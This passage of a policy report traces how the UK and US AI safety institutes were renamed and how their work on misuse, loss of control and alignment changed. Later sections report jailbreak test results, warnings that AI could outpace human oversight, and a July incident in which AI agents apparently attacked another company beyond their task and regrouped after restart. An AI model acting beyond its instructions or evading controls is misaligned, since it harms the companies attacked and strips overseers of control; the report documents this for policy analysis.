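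If funders use the labels to decide who may apply, applicants have a reason to describe the same work in whichever word the funder prefers. Two awards hint at this, though both descriptions may simply be accurate. The Virginia project has "adversarial" in its title and won money from a programme that excluded adversaries, but a computer that searches for dangerous traffic can fairly be called "adversarial". The NSF grant on learning vehicles justifies security by its benefits for safety, but a hacked car really is less safe. Showing that a team had recast its work would require two applications from the same people, one under each word, with the same experiments in both. The evidence for the practice is at best anecdotal, though the road-sign proposal suggests that it would take little rewriting.

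## The UK change from AI Safety Institute to AI Security Institute

Peter Kyle explained the British institute's new name in three texts. His department issued a press release on 14 February 2025, the day he made the announcement in Munich. On 24 February he wrote to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the Commons science committee, and made a written statement to Parliament. Much of the wording is the same in all three, but the press release covers only dangers from people who use AI to do harm. In the letter and the statement, Kyle added the danger that AI systems might cause harm by themselves.

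### Growth, Paris and Anthropic

The government's main interest in AI at the time was economic growth. In January 2025 it had launched the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which it hoped would make Britain one of the world's biggest centres of AI innovation. In his written statement, published as UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), Kyle argued that the country could prosper from AI only if it reduced the risks. According to the government's press release, a stronger institute would raise public confidence in AI, people and firms would then use it more, and the economy would grow.

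That argument does not depend on the word "security". A patient who fears a hospital's AI will make mistakes is probably as reluctant to accept AI as a bank customer who fears criminals will use it to rob him.

The announcement also came three days after the end of the AI Action Summit in Paris, where Britain had declined to sign the declaration. Kyle's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had still been using the word "safety" a few weeks before he dropped it from the institute's name. Shortly before the summit, the department told Onwurah that the new International AI Safety Report was a "landmark moment for international collaboration on AI safety".

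The same press release announced an agreement with Anthropic. The UK government's *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* lists it as a memorandum of understanding "on AI opportunities". The government and Anthropic planned to share ideas about using AI in public services and scientific research. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in the release that the company would also keep working with the institute.

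The government's new Sovereign AI unit negotiated the agreement, so the institute's testers did not become Anthropic's business partners. But the government now wanted Anthropic both to help with growth and to give access to its models for testing, and it could not compel the company to do either.

### What Kyle added and what he ruled out

Kyle's three texts describe four additions to the institute's work:

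- A criminal misuse team, working jointly with the Home Office (the interior ministry), would study crimes that AI makes easier. One of its subjects was how to stop abusers from using AI to make images of child sexual abuse.
- The institute would assess frontier models with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Ministry of Defence's science organisation.
- It would work with the wider national security community, including the National Cyber Security Centre and the Laboratory for AI Security Research.
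- It would take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed".

The criminal misuse team was clearly new, but the defence work may already have been under way. The press release describes this work in the future tense. In his letter to Onwurah, however, Kyle (2025) wrote that the institute would "continue to work closely" with its partners, and that its scientists collaborated with the defence laboratory on dual-use capabilities, meaning abilities that help with both legitimate science and weapons. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, spoke of a "deepening partnership" with the national security community, which is probably more accurate than the press release's wording.

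Kyle said he had given the last item as an instruction. In the written statement, he praised American companies for taking security risks seriously, then said that Britain needed to examine every model, wherever its developer was based. He named no other country. The institute's 2026 tests of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, are the kind of work he asked for.

He also ruled out a focus on bias and freedom of speech, and his explanation changed slightly over the ten days. According to the press release, the institute "will not focus" on them. In the letter, Kyle added that other parts of his department were dealing with them. For example, its Fairness Innovation Challenge supported ways of reducing discrimination by AI systems. In the written statement he used the present tense, saying the team's work "doesn't centre on" them and that the new name reflected priorities it had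 "always focussed on".

Kyle may have been narrowing the institute's work, as the future tense suggests, or describing its existing scope, as the present tense suggests. He did not name any projects that would end or teams that would close.

The exclusion is easier to apply to some cases than to others. If a chatbot gives women worse career advice than men, the institute can leave the problem to the department's fairness programme. If a hostile state uses the chatbot to flood an election campaign with invented news, the case involves both national security and speech. Kyle presumably did not mean to exclude that case, since he said he wanted to protect Britain's "democratic values" from people who would use AI against them, but he doesn't explain in his texts where the exclusion ends.

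### The harms behind each name

In 2023, the UK government explained the original name in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* by describing the harms it wanted to understand: deliberate misuse, harm to society and the possible loss of control over advanced systems. This is AI safety in the wide sense. The table compares this account with Kyle's three texts.

| Harm | 2023 paper | Press release, 14 February 2025 | Letter and statement, 24 February 2025 |
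|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons | included | included, with biological weapons | included, with biological weapons |
| Cyber-attacks | included | included | included |
| Disinformation | included | not mentioned | not mentioned |
| Chatbots that encourage harmful actions | included | not mentioned | not mentioned |
| Biased advice | included | outside the focus | outside the focus |
| Loss of control | included | not mentioned | included, as risks "from the models themselves" |

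The main subject dropped in the change was harms to society. The government had included biased advice among its reasons for creating the institute, so Kyle's claim that the new name matched what the team had "always focussed on" does not fit the founding paper well. It may still be a fair description of how the staff spent their time, because a founding paper sets out what a government hopes to cover, and a team that is hiring its first scientists cannot cover everything at once.

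The press release uses "security" mainly in two of the three senses. It opens with national security, and its examples of fraud and child sexual abuse belong to security against misuse. It hardly mentions system security. The institute's new partners included cyber security specialists, but Kyle did not ask the institute to concentrate on protecting models from theft or training data from poisoning, so a computer scientist who knew only the new name would probably guess wrongly about its main work.

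Kyle's letter to Onwurah uses "security" even more broadly. Citing the International AI Safety Report, he counted risks from the models themselves among future security risks, which treats safety in the narrow sense as a kind of security. National security is the closest of the three meanings, since a system that nobody could stop might threaten the state even if nobody intended it, much as a pandemic could. Security against misuse does not fit, because nobody is misusing the system.

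The press release left out loss of control, so a reader could reasonably have concluded that the institute was dropping the subject. The letter, ten days later, ruled out that reading. There is no evidence that Kyle changed his mind in between. He may have left the subject out of the press release because a general audience would find fraud easier to picture than a machine that escapes its makers' control.

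### "From the start"

Hogarth said in the press release that the institute's focus "from the start has been on security". Its history offers some support for this. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces the institute to a meeting in 2023 between Rishi Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak recalled them telling him that AI was advancing quickly, with profound implications for government, jobs and national security. The founding paper also covers cyber-attacks and chemical weapons.

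But Sunak's list also included jobs, and the founding paper covers much more than security in any ordinary sense. Hogarth went on to say that the institute had built a team to evaluate "serious risks to the public". If he meant this by "security", his claim is true, but it would have been equally true if he had said "safety".

Kyle introduced "the changes I'm announcing today", then said the institute's work "won't change" and promised a "renewed focus" in the same sentence. The more reasonable reading is that the institute would keep doing its existing work and add to it, which can be checked against what it did next. Taken literally, the promise was false as soon as he made it, because a new criminal misuse team is a change.

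### What the institute did next

The AI Security Institute lists its publications by date on its website. The following selection, with other announcements from 2025 and 2026, shows how its subjects developed:

- 18 December 2024: an evaluation of OpenAI's o1 model before its release.
- 11 March 2025: an account of its approach to technical solutions for misuse and loss of control.
- 3 April 2025: the award of 20 "Systemic Safety" grants.
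- 6 May 2025: a new research agenda.
- 17 July 2025: an international exercise on testing AI agents, covering leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyber security.
- 30 July 2025: the Alignment Project, a fund for alignment research.
- December 2025: the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, on two years of testing.
- 26 February 2026: a way to measure how much AI models help with fraud and cybercrime.
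- 21 May 2026: a report on whether AI systems will become harder to oversee.
- 8 June 2026: a benchmark based on how users question an AI system about its identity.

The post of 11 March 2025 is good evidence that Kyle kept his promise. In it, the institute gave loss of control as much prominence as misuse, less than four weeks after a press release that left out loss of control. The institute also kept using the word "safety" for its grants. It had probably planned both the grants and the post before the announcement, so they show that the renaming did not stop work in progress, but not how it affected later plans.

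The AI Security Institute had a better opportunity to change direction when it published its research agenda in May 2025. *Our Research Agenda* warns in its introduction of "serious security risks" that the country must address to secure public trust and safe adoption, closely following Kyle's language. The institute described its purpose as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. In 2023 the government had also said that the first step was to understand the capabilities and risks of these systems. The stated mission therefore stayed much the same, although the reason for pursuing it moved towards security.

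### Alignment, influence and society

The Alignment Project was the institute's clearest commitment to safety in the narrow sense. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the institute led a coalition that included Canada's AI Safety Institute, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic and several research funders. The project offered over £15 million for research on keeping AI systems transparent, responsive to human oversight and faithful to people's goals as they become more capable. Yoshua Bengio joined its advisory board.

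Kyle said at the launch that alignment was "at the heart of the work the Institute has been leading since day one". In February he had said that the institute's priorities had always been security risks, naming weapons, cyber-attacks and crime. The two accounts are compatible only if alignment counts as a security subject. Kyle apparently thought it did, because he went on to describe the work as "safeguarding our national security". He would have had no reason to stretch the word "security" in this way if he had wanted to end alignment research.

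There is less evidence about social effects, but in 2026 the AI Security Institute published the identity benchmark under the heading "Human Influence". The benchmark covers text and speech in five languages and reflects how real users try to find out what they are talking to. It is relevant to deception and persuasion because people may trust a system differently if they think it is human. The institute's work therefore still extended beyond weapons and crime.

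In February 2026 the AI Security Institute published an item about three complicated fraud and cybercrime scenarios under another of its website headings, "Societal Resilience". The heading sounds like the old category of harm to society, but the content is close to what Kyle had asked of the criminal misuse team. One publication is too few to show that the institute's social research in general had turned towards crime, though it is consistent with such a change.

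The *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives the best view across the change of name, because the institute's measurements started under the old name and continued under the new one. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* gives some of the results:

- Models' success on cyber tasks at the level of an apprentice rose from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025.
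- In 2025 a model completed an expert-level cyber task for the first time. The task required up to ten years of experience.
- Models could complete hour-long software engineering tasks more than 40% of the time, compared with under 5% two years earlier.
- The institute's testers took about 40 times as long to find a "universal jailbreak" (a general way around a model's safeguards) in a newer generation of models as in the one before.

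The last result means that if the testers had needed ten minutes for the older model, they would have needed nearly seven hours for the newer one. They still succeeded against every system they tested, so a patient attacker might have too.

These results, like the report's work on autonomy, could have come from a safety institute or a security institute. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes early signs of capabilities linked to autonomy, which appeared only in controlled experiments. At that point the institute had seen no harmful or spontaneous behaviour by a model in its tests, but it did see such behaviour in its test runs in July 2026.

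None of this shows how the institute divided its staff. Suppose 40 people worked on loss of control before the renaming, and managers later moved 20 of them to fraud. The other 20 could still publish a report or two each year, so the list of publications would look much the same. The institute also publishes only part of its work, and findings about weapons are presumably more likely to stay private than findings about alignment. The public record may therefore understate the amount of security work.

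Within those limits, the evidence supports the weaker version of Kyle's promise. The institute continued to study loss of control and alignment, and it did more work on crime. Bias was the only existing subject that Kyle clearly removed, and nobody has identified a project that ended because he removed it.

### Who ran it

The institute's leadership changed more than its list of subjects did. Its founding director, Oliver Ilott, moved to a more senior post in the department later in 2025. Adam Beaumont, formerly the chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, replaced him as interim director. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* said the appointment appeared to "cement" the institute's focus on national security. Beaumont said he wanted the institute to become a lasting authority on "AI security".

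This looks like stronger evidence of a change than anything Kyle wrote, because a director influences what the staff work on every day. But Beaumont was in charge only briefly. Henry de Zoete was director by 7 September 2026, when the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) wrote to the institute. Kyle was also responsible for the institute's work for only a few months after promising that it would not change, because Liz Kendall succeeded him as technology secretary in 2025.

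Jade Leung also provided continuity. She helped set up the institute and build its research programme, and was its chief technology officer until the end of September 2026. From August 2025 she was also the Prime Minister's adviser on AI. On 23 September, the Cabinet Office announced in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) that she would give up both full-time jobs because of personal circumstances. She would become the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, and would hold a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution.

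The announcement, made nineteen months after Kyle removed "safety" from the institute's name, uses the phrase "AI safety and security" three times, once in a statement from Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI. Officials apparently needed both words to describe the work of one of the institute's builders.

### Withheld models and calls for a law

In September 2026, access to models was a more urgent problem for the institute than its name. LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'* cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. Asked about this in the Commons, Andy Burnham said that AI posed risks to national security but might also help keep the country safer. The Cabinet Office said that the institute was still working with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ahead of its public release the week before.

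Later that month, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that both companies would refuse to let the institute test their new models. This would be Anthropic's second refusal in a month.

These reports show a weakness in Kyle's instruction to test models from anywhere, open or closed. The institute needs a developer's permission only for closed models, so Chinese models with published weights may be easier for it to examine than the most capable models from the American companies Kyle had praised.

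In that story, LBC still called the institute the "AI Safety Institute" and Narayan the "AI safety minister". The new name had not fully caught on with journalists, although the Cabinet Office described Britain as a world leader in "AI security" in its reply.

Parliament was growing impatient at about the same time. The Business and Trade Committee complained that it had asked to meet the institute in July and waited nearly two months for confirmation. In September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. Human rights law covers discrimination and freedom of expression, the two subjects Kyle had placed outside the institute's focus. Such a regulator might therefore have to deal with harms that the institute's evaluators do not concentrate on, and would need to find expertise on them elsewhere.

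On 12 October 2026, the AI Security Institute published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, in which it offered to help developers agree on better practices that might later inform formal standards. It said it was "not seeking to mandate requirements".

The same post argues that risks are now emerging earlier, while companies are still developing a model. This moves attention away from the fraudsters and weapon-makers mentioned in Kyle's press release, because ordinary criminals do not have a model before its release unless someone steals it. At that stage, the people most exposed to the model's faults are the developers who work with it.

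### The directors' letter of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, the British government published a four-page letter dated 29 November. According to the AI Security Institute, its directors, de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, signed it. The letter's central warning is about loss of control.

The directors wrote that they believed, though they were highly uncertain, that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that Burnham read out this conclusion to a committee of MPs. The directors also wrote that "current safety techniques have significant limitations" and that there was no reliable evidence they would be adequate for much more capable systems.

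Their main reason was that AI companies increasingly use AI to build the next models. According to a summary in the Russian business magazine Inc., the directors thought that this could speed up progress considerably as early as 2027. They drew on the institute's three years of research and on figures that the companies had shared:

- At Anthropic, Claude did most of the work in 26% of research tasks in August 2026, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February.
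- At OpenAI, the average researcher was directing AI agents that did the equivalent of almost six eight-hour days of work every day. At the start of the year, the figure had been about half a day.

Anthropic had not recorded any case of AI developing a new model entirely by itself. The directors were concerned that this might happen through recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds a more capable one, which then builds another. Changes that used to take years might then take much less time.

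They argued that partial automation is dangerous too. Suppose a company's engineers can check 1,000 changes to its software a day, and its AI agents start making 10,000. The company has to slow down, leave 9,000 changes unchecked or use other AI systems to check them. If an AI checker misses a fault in the software that trains or monitors models, the fault may affect the next generation of models, including those that will check later changes. This can happen without anyone attacking the company or any model pursuing goals of its own.

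The directors noted that companies use their most powerful models internally for months before releasing them, and may never release some. Officials could therefore learn about a dangerous capability long after it had appeared. The institute planned to publish draft voluntary standards within weeks, covering the monitoring of frontier models, openness about automated research, and risk management.

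They acknowledged that progress might be slowed by shortages of computing power or new training data, or by the models' difficulty in interpreting ambiguous results. They also acknowledged that much of the evidence came from the developers' own assessments. A company that rates its own model's contribution to research has commercial reasons to want a high rating, and the institute could not always check these ratings.

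In the report's terms, the letter is mostly about AI safety in the narrow sense. The main danger it describes involves no adversary, and the remedies the directors named were "safety techniques" and the ability to "oversee and control". The warning also resembles one the government gave when it founded the institute in 2023, that "our ability to develop powerful systems outpaces our ability to make them safe". The institute changed its name between the two warnings, but it was still worried about the gap between AI's capabilities and people's ability to manage them.

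Security against misuse remained part of the institute's work and of Burnham's case to the MPs. IT Pro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* cites the institute's finding that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete by itself had been doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the doubling time had fallen to under five months. Doubling every eight months makes the tasks almost three times as long after a year, and doubling every five months makes them more than five times as long. Burnham also said that AI tools had helped someone attack the computers of the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state benefits.

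Burnham used different words for the problem of keeping AI under human control and the problem of cyber attacks. 10 Downing Street announced that he would put "AI safety" at the top of the agenda when Britain led the G20 in 2027, and that he hoped to agree a "Manchester Compact" on it, with human control over AI as its core principle. For attacks at home, he offered a Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would toughen the rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, and require organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The AI Security Institute was to draft the international standards for what Burnham called safety.

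## The US change to a name with neither word, and the names other governments chose

Peter Kyle replaced "safety" with "security", whereas Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, removed "safety" without adding "security". Most of the work Lutnick gave the renamed centre nevertheless concerned security in some sense.

### From the Biden order to June 2025

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI created the American institute, according to MeriTalk, a news site on federal technology. The first of the order's eight principles was that AI "must be safe and secure". The Republican Party promised in its 2024 platform to repeal the order. According to The National, the party called it "dangerous" and accused Biden of imposing "radical left-wing ideas" on the technology. Since the order used both words together, the party was not objecting to "safety" in particular.

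Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. He then told officials, according to the text reproduced by CustomsMobile, to review all "policies, directives, regulations, orders, and other actions" taken under it, which left the institute's future uncertain.

Vice President JD Vance attacked the word "safety" itself in a speech at the Paris summit on 11 February. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. He also suggested that large companies ask for safety rules because the rules hurt their smaller rivals. But in the same speech he promised to protect American AI and chips from theft and misuse, which is a good deal of what other people call security.

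Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's director, left that month, and the press reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss several hundred recently hired employees, some of them at the institute. Nobody seems to have published a count of how many employees the institute lost. In March, about three months before the institute dropped "safety" from its name, Wired reported that NIST had rewritten the research agreement for members of the institute's consortium. NIST had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness", and now wanted members to work on reducing "ideological bias".

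### Lutnick's statement

The US Department of Commerce's statement of 3 June 2025 uses "safety" only in the old name. It uses "national security" four times, including twice in a quotation from Lutnick. He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". He also said that the centre would make sure AI systems "remain secure to our national security standards".

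Lutnick gave no examples of the censorship or the regulations. He was most likely referring to Biden's order, which had used the Defense Production Act to make developers of the most powerful models report their training and test results to the government. Biden had justified this regulation on national security grounds. But the complaint fits the institute poorly, because the institute tested models under voluntary agreements and had no power to limit anyone.

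Objecting to false claims of national security while acting on true ones is not strictly contradictory, but someone has to tell them apart. The only test in the statement is the word "demonstrable". The centre was to evaluate capabilities that might threaten national security and to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".

"Demonstrable" could mean that testers can show the danger in an experiment, for example by measuring how much a model helps a beginner with a step in making a toxin. It could also mean that the harm has already happened. Biological weapons made with a chatbot's help would not meet the second definition, yet Lutnick listed biosecurity, so he presumably meant the first. Loss of control is not on the list, though the words "such as" leave room for it. In June 2025, an official who wanted to exclude it could have dismissed it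 as speculation.

The centre's other tasks involve "security" in several senses. One task is to write guidelines for improving the security of AI systems. This is system security, which Kyle hardly addressed in his announcement in Britain. Another is to look for weaknesses and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems, including backdoors. If an American hospital installed a foreign coding model that inserted a hidden flaw into its software, the hospital would have a system security problem, and the government might have a national security problem.

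Two of the centre's tasks had little to do with safety or security. One was to assess international competition in AI, including how widely people adopt foreign systems. The other was to represent the United States abroad, "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, and secure American dominance of international standards.

The last task could conflict with the centre's testing. If the centre found that an American model gives dangerous help with chemical weapons, publishing the result would help other governments protect themselves, but it would also give them an argument for regulating the model. There is no public evidence that the centre has suppressed a finding to avoid this. Neither Kyle nor his officials gave UK AISI a comparable task.

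FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* concluded at the time that the centre's primary role looked "more or less the same". That was a fair description of the testing and the voluntary agreements, but the competition and diplomacy tasks changed the purpose of the testing.

### The same tasks under both names

The centre was already working on national security when it was called a safety institute. In November 2024 it set up a taskforce on Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS). According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the founding members included the Department of Defense, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Department of Energy and ten of its laboratories. The taskforce's subjects ranged from nuclear and biological security to conventional military capabilities. It kept growing after the centre was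 renamed, and by May 2026 it had participants from more than ten agencies.

CAISI also kept the agreements with developers. US AISI signed its first, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, and CAISI continued to work with both companies and added three more in 2026. NIST also lists a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit, and an arrangement with the General Services Administration to evaluate AI that federal agencies are thinking of buying. CAISI has also continued to work with UK AISI.

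CAISI's clearest new emphasis was on Chinese models. In September 2025, it published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models. It reported that one of them complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. It also counted how often the models repeated the Chinese Communist Party's version of events. A safety institute might well have run the jailbreak test, but the count of Party claims follows from Lutnick's concern with foreign influence. CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and GLM-5.2 later that year.

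Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had recommended this kind of work. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the plan mainly as a call to remove onerous regulations. But the plan also gave CAISI a part in research on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), on keeping AI systems under control and on making them resistant to attack. The first two are standard subjects in AI safety, though the administration had dropped "safety" from CAISI's name a few weeks earlier.

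### A definition of loss of control

The centre's strongest link to safety in the narrow sense is a set of ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test AI agents, which it published on 16 October 2026 with the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center and the cyber-defence agency CISA. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes the practices as the first government guidance of this kind.

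The three agencies defined an "SI control incident" ("SI" stands for "super intelligence") as one in which one or more agents take significant "uninstructed actions" that break the limits their operator has set on the task or on human oversight. The AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas the system is the target of a cybersecurity incident. Bloomfield and Rushby similarly separate security from safety by the direction of harm.

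The definition fits the attack on Hugging Face well. OpenAI had told its agents to solve test problems, not to break into another company, so the attack was a control incident for OpenAI and a cybersecurity incident for Hugging Face. The agencies accept that the two can overlap, so nobody has to choose one label for the attack.

They also avoid the question of whether a model can intend an attack. An action counts as uninstructed if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it. Suppose an agent reads a web page on which a thief has hidden an order to transfer money, and it obeys. The transfer is not primarily a control incident, because the thief instructed it. It would be one if the agent had transferred the money because it decided that this would help with its task. As with poisoned training data, an investigator may struggle to tell the two cases apart, because the transfer alone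 does not show whether there was a thief.

Some of the practices would have applied directly to the July events. The agencies advise operators to check before restarting that their new controls would have caught the original incident, for example by replaying it. OpenAI's agents had a new message board within a day of its restart. The agencies also recommend cross-checking evidence with models from outside the family involved in the incident, but Wijk and colleagues had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack.

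This guidance weakens the idea that a body without "safety" in its name would ignore loss of control, but it doesn't show that Lutnick planned work on that risk in 2025. By October 2026 the risk had become demonstrable in either sense of the word, and the government was under pressure to respond.

### The consortium and its bias group

The centre's outside consortium kept "safety" in its name until 29 May 2026, when NIST renamed it. NIST said the new name reflected the group's "newly expanded goals", including innovation and adoption. According to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*, the change followed a recommendation in the AI Action Plan. The consortium had grown from about 200 members to about 280, but NIST had published so little about its meetings or results that outsiders could not tell what it had been doing.

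It now has six task groups:

- how to test and evaluate AI systems
- the risks of AI and its effects
- the science behind measurement and evaluation
- bias in generative tools, and the tools' other limitations
- documentation cards
- chemical and biological security

One of the earlier working groups was titled "safety & security". The weapons group now has "security" in its title, and no group has "safety" in its title.

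The bias group is surprising, because Kyle had placed bias outside UK AISI's focus and NIST had removed "AI fairness" from its own agreement with consortium members. But "bias" has more than one meaning in American politics. A researcher might use it for a recruitment tool that marks down women's applications. The Trump administration uses it mostly for political slant, and in July 2025 Trump signed an order to keep models with "ideological biases" out of the federal government. The group's title covers both meanings, so it doesn't prove that NIST went back to its earlier work on fairness.

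### Leaders, publications and legal basis

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, to direct the centre, and then replaced him with Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, writes that the department changed its mind while Burns was still going through the hiring process, but the Associated Press reports that it hired him and fired him within days. Fall resigned in July after three months, according to Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns* (2026). MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* reports that Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, took over as acting director. The centre still had no permanent director in November.

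The centre also published less. On 26 June, Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, asked two White House officials in *CAISI Letter* (Budd, 2026) about reports that someone had directed the centre to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. In November, the Associated Press story carried by ABC News still described the centre as having stopped publishing its research. Some critics worried that officials might alter or mute its findings to please the industry. Others thought that closer ties to the White House could make it more prominent.

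"Stopped publishing" slightly overstates the change. The October guidance came out well after Budd's letter, and the centre's web page carries its assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model. The halt may apply mainly to results on American models. That would fit the public record, but no official has confirmed it. If so, the public can read about the faults the centre finds in foreign systems but not those it finds in American ones.

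In a White House order of 2 June 2026, Trump gave the director of a different agency, the NSA, the power to decide which models count as "covered frontier models", after consulting other officials. Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The Commerce Department, through NIST, is only one of the bodies consulted on the scheme. Lutnick had put the centre in charge of unclassified evaluations, but the new scheme depends on a classified evaluation.

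No statute establishes the centre. It rests on decisions of the executive branch, so Lutnick could rename it by announcement, and a later secretary could close it the same way. Representative Obernolte's bill would establish it in law and, according to Roll Call, rename it the "Center for AI Security and Innovation". The new name would keep the initials CAISI but replace "Standards" with "Security", the word Britain chose. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously, but it had not become law as of June.

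A different proposal, the American AI Security Act, would give the testing to the NSA. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the bill, introduced on 10 November 2026, would have the Commerce Department write the rules and require developers to give the NSA their models for a 30-day review before release. But *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that a bipartisan group of House members founded an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus the same month. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, and bills that do not pass before the new Congress meets in January will lapse, so the centre's legal position was still unsettled in December.

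### "Super intelligence"

The centre's third name came from a government-wide change in vocabulary. On 22 September 2026, Trump told the United Nations that the word "artificial" made the technology "sound fake", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. A week later he ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" and "SI" instead. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* describes the change as an attempt to improve public opinion of AI, and cites a poll in which 71% wanted stricter guardrails.

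Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* quotes the order's definition, under which "super intelligence" means whatever the existing statute calls artificial intelligence. For federal purposes the term therefore includes spam filters, and the order does not extend anyone's work to a new technology. Researchers still use the word for the hypothetical machines that Bostrom and Yudkowsky feared. Trump gave his science adviser 60 days, until late November, to propose a definition in law.

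Agencies applied the order unevenly. The day after Trump signed it, NIST updated a topic page first published in 2017. The page is now titled *Super intelligence*, but it still links to the "AI Risk Management Framework" because the order exempts older documents. The NSA's centre replaced "AI" with "super intelligence" in its title but kept "security". The name of NIST's centre still contains neither "safety" nor "security".

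A new White House body also takes its name from the new vocabulary. On 4 October, days after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* reports that Trump created the force under pressure from lawmakers and AI executives for stronger safeguards, and that its work includes cybersecurity, biosecurity, standards and the way companies report breaches. Much of that overlaps with the centre's job. The force has 120 days to make recommendations, so officials may not decide until 2027 how the two bodies will divide the work.

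### The names other governments chose

Most other governments with a comparable body chose "safety". The table gives the name each adopted when it announced the body.

| Government | Body | Date | Word | Main remit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | AI Safety Institute | February 2024 | safety | guides to evaluation and testing by attack; standards |
| Singapore | AI Safety Institute | May 2024 | safety | university research on testing and safer models |
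| South Korea | AI Safety Institute | November 2024 | safety | risk evaluation, policy research, cooperation with industry |
| Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute | November 2024 | safety | research grants and government research projects |
| India | IndiaAI Safety Institute | January 2025 | safety | a network of universities working on bias, deepfakes and privacy, among other subjects |
| Australia | AI Safety Institute | November 2025 | safety | monitoring and testing AI; advice to regulators |
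| France | National Institute for the Evaluation and Security of AI (INESIA) | January 2025 | *sécurité* | risks to national security, evaluation of models, support for regulators |
| European Union | AI Office | January 2024 | neither | enforcing EU law on general-purpose models |

Australia's choice is the most informative, because its government announced an "AI Safety Institute" months after Britain and the United States had both dropped "safety" from their institutes' names. France is harder to classify, because the *sécurité* in its institute's name does not correspond exactly to either English term. French also has the word *sûreté*, which means safety in a nuclear plant and security at an airport. Canada's institute has the same initials as the American centre, CAISI, and had them first.

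In November 2024 the United States hosted the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 its members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The old name no longer fitted two of the network's most prominent members and had never quite fitted the EU's AI Office. Like Lutnick, the members avoided the argument over "safety" and "security" by naming the group after its methods.

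The AI summits dropped "safety" from their names before governments renamed the institutes. Britain held the AI Safety Summit in 2023, South Korea the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, France the AI Action Summit in 2025 and India the AI Impact Summit in 2026. These names are a poor guide to what the summits covered. At Seoul, the first summit without "safety" in its name, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments.

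The institutes' names are also a poor guide to their work. India's institute has "safety" in its name, but its early projects were mostly about bias, deepfakes and privacy, not loss of control. UK AISI and the American centre no longer have the word in their names, yet UK AISI leads a large fund for alignment research and the American centre helped define a control incident. The EU's AI Office has neither word in its name, but the code of practice it oversees for the most capable models has a "Safety and Security" chapter that covers loss of control. The word "security" is also not a reliable sign of ties to defence and intelligence, since the American institute was running TRAINS with the NSA when it still had "safety" in its name.

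A body's legal powers and place in government explain more about what it does than its name does. The AI Office can demand information from developers and fine them because EU law gives it those powers. Singapore's institute does university research because the government placed it in a university. Canada's institute distributes grants because the government gave it money for them.

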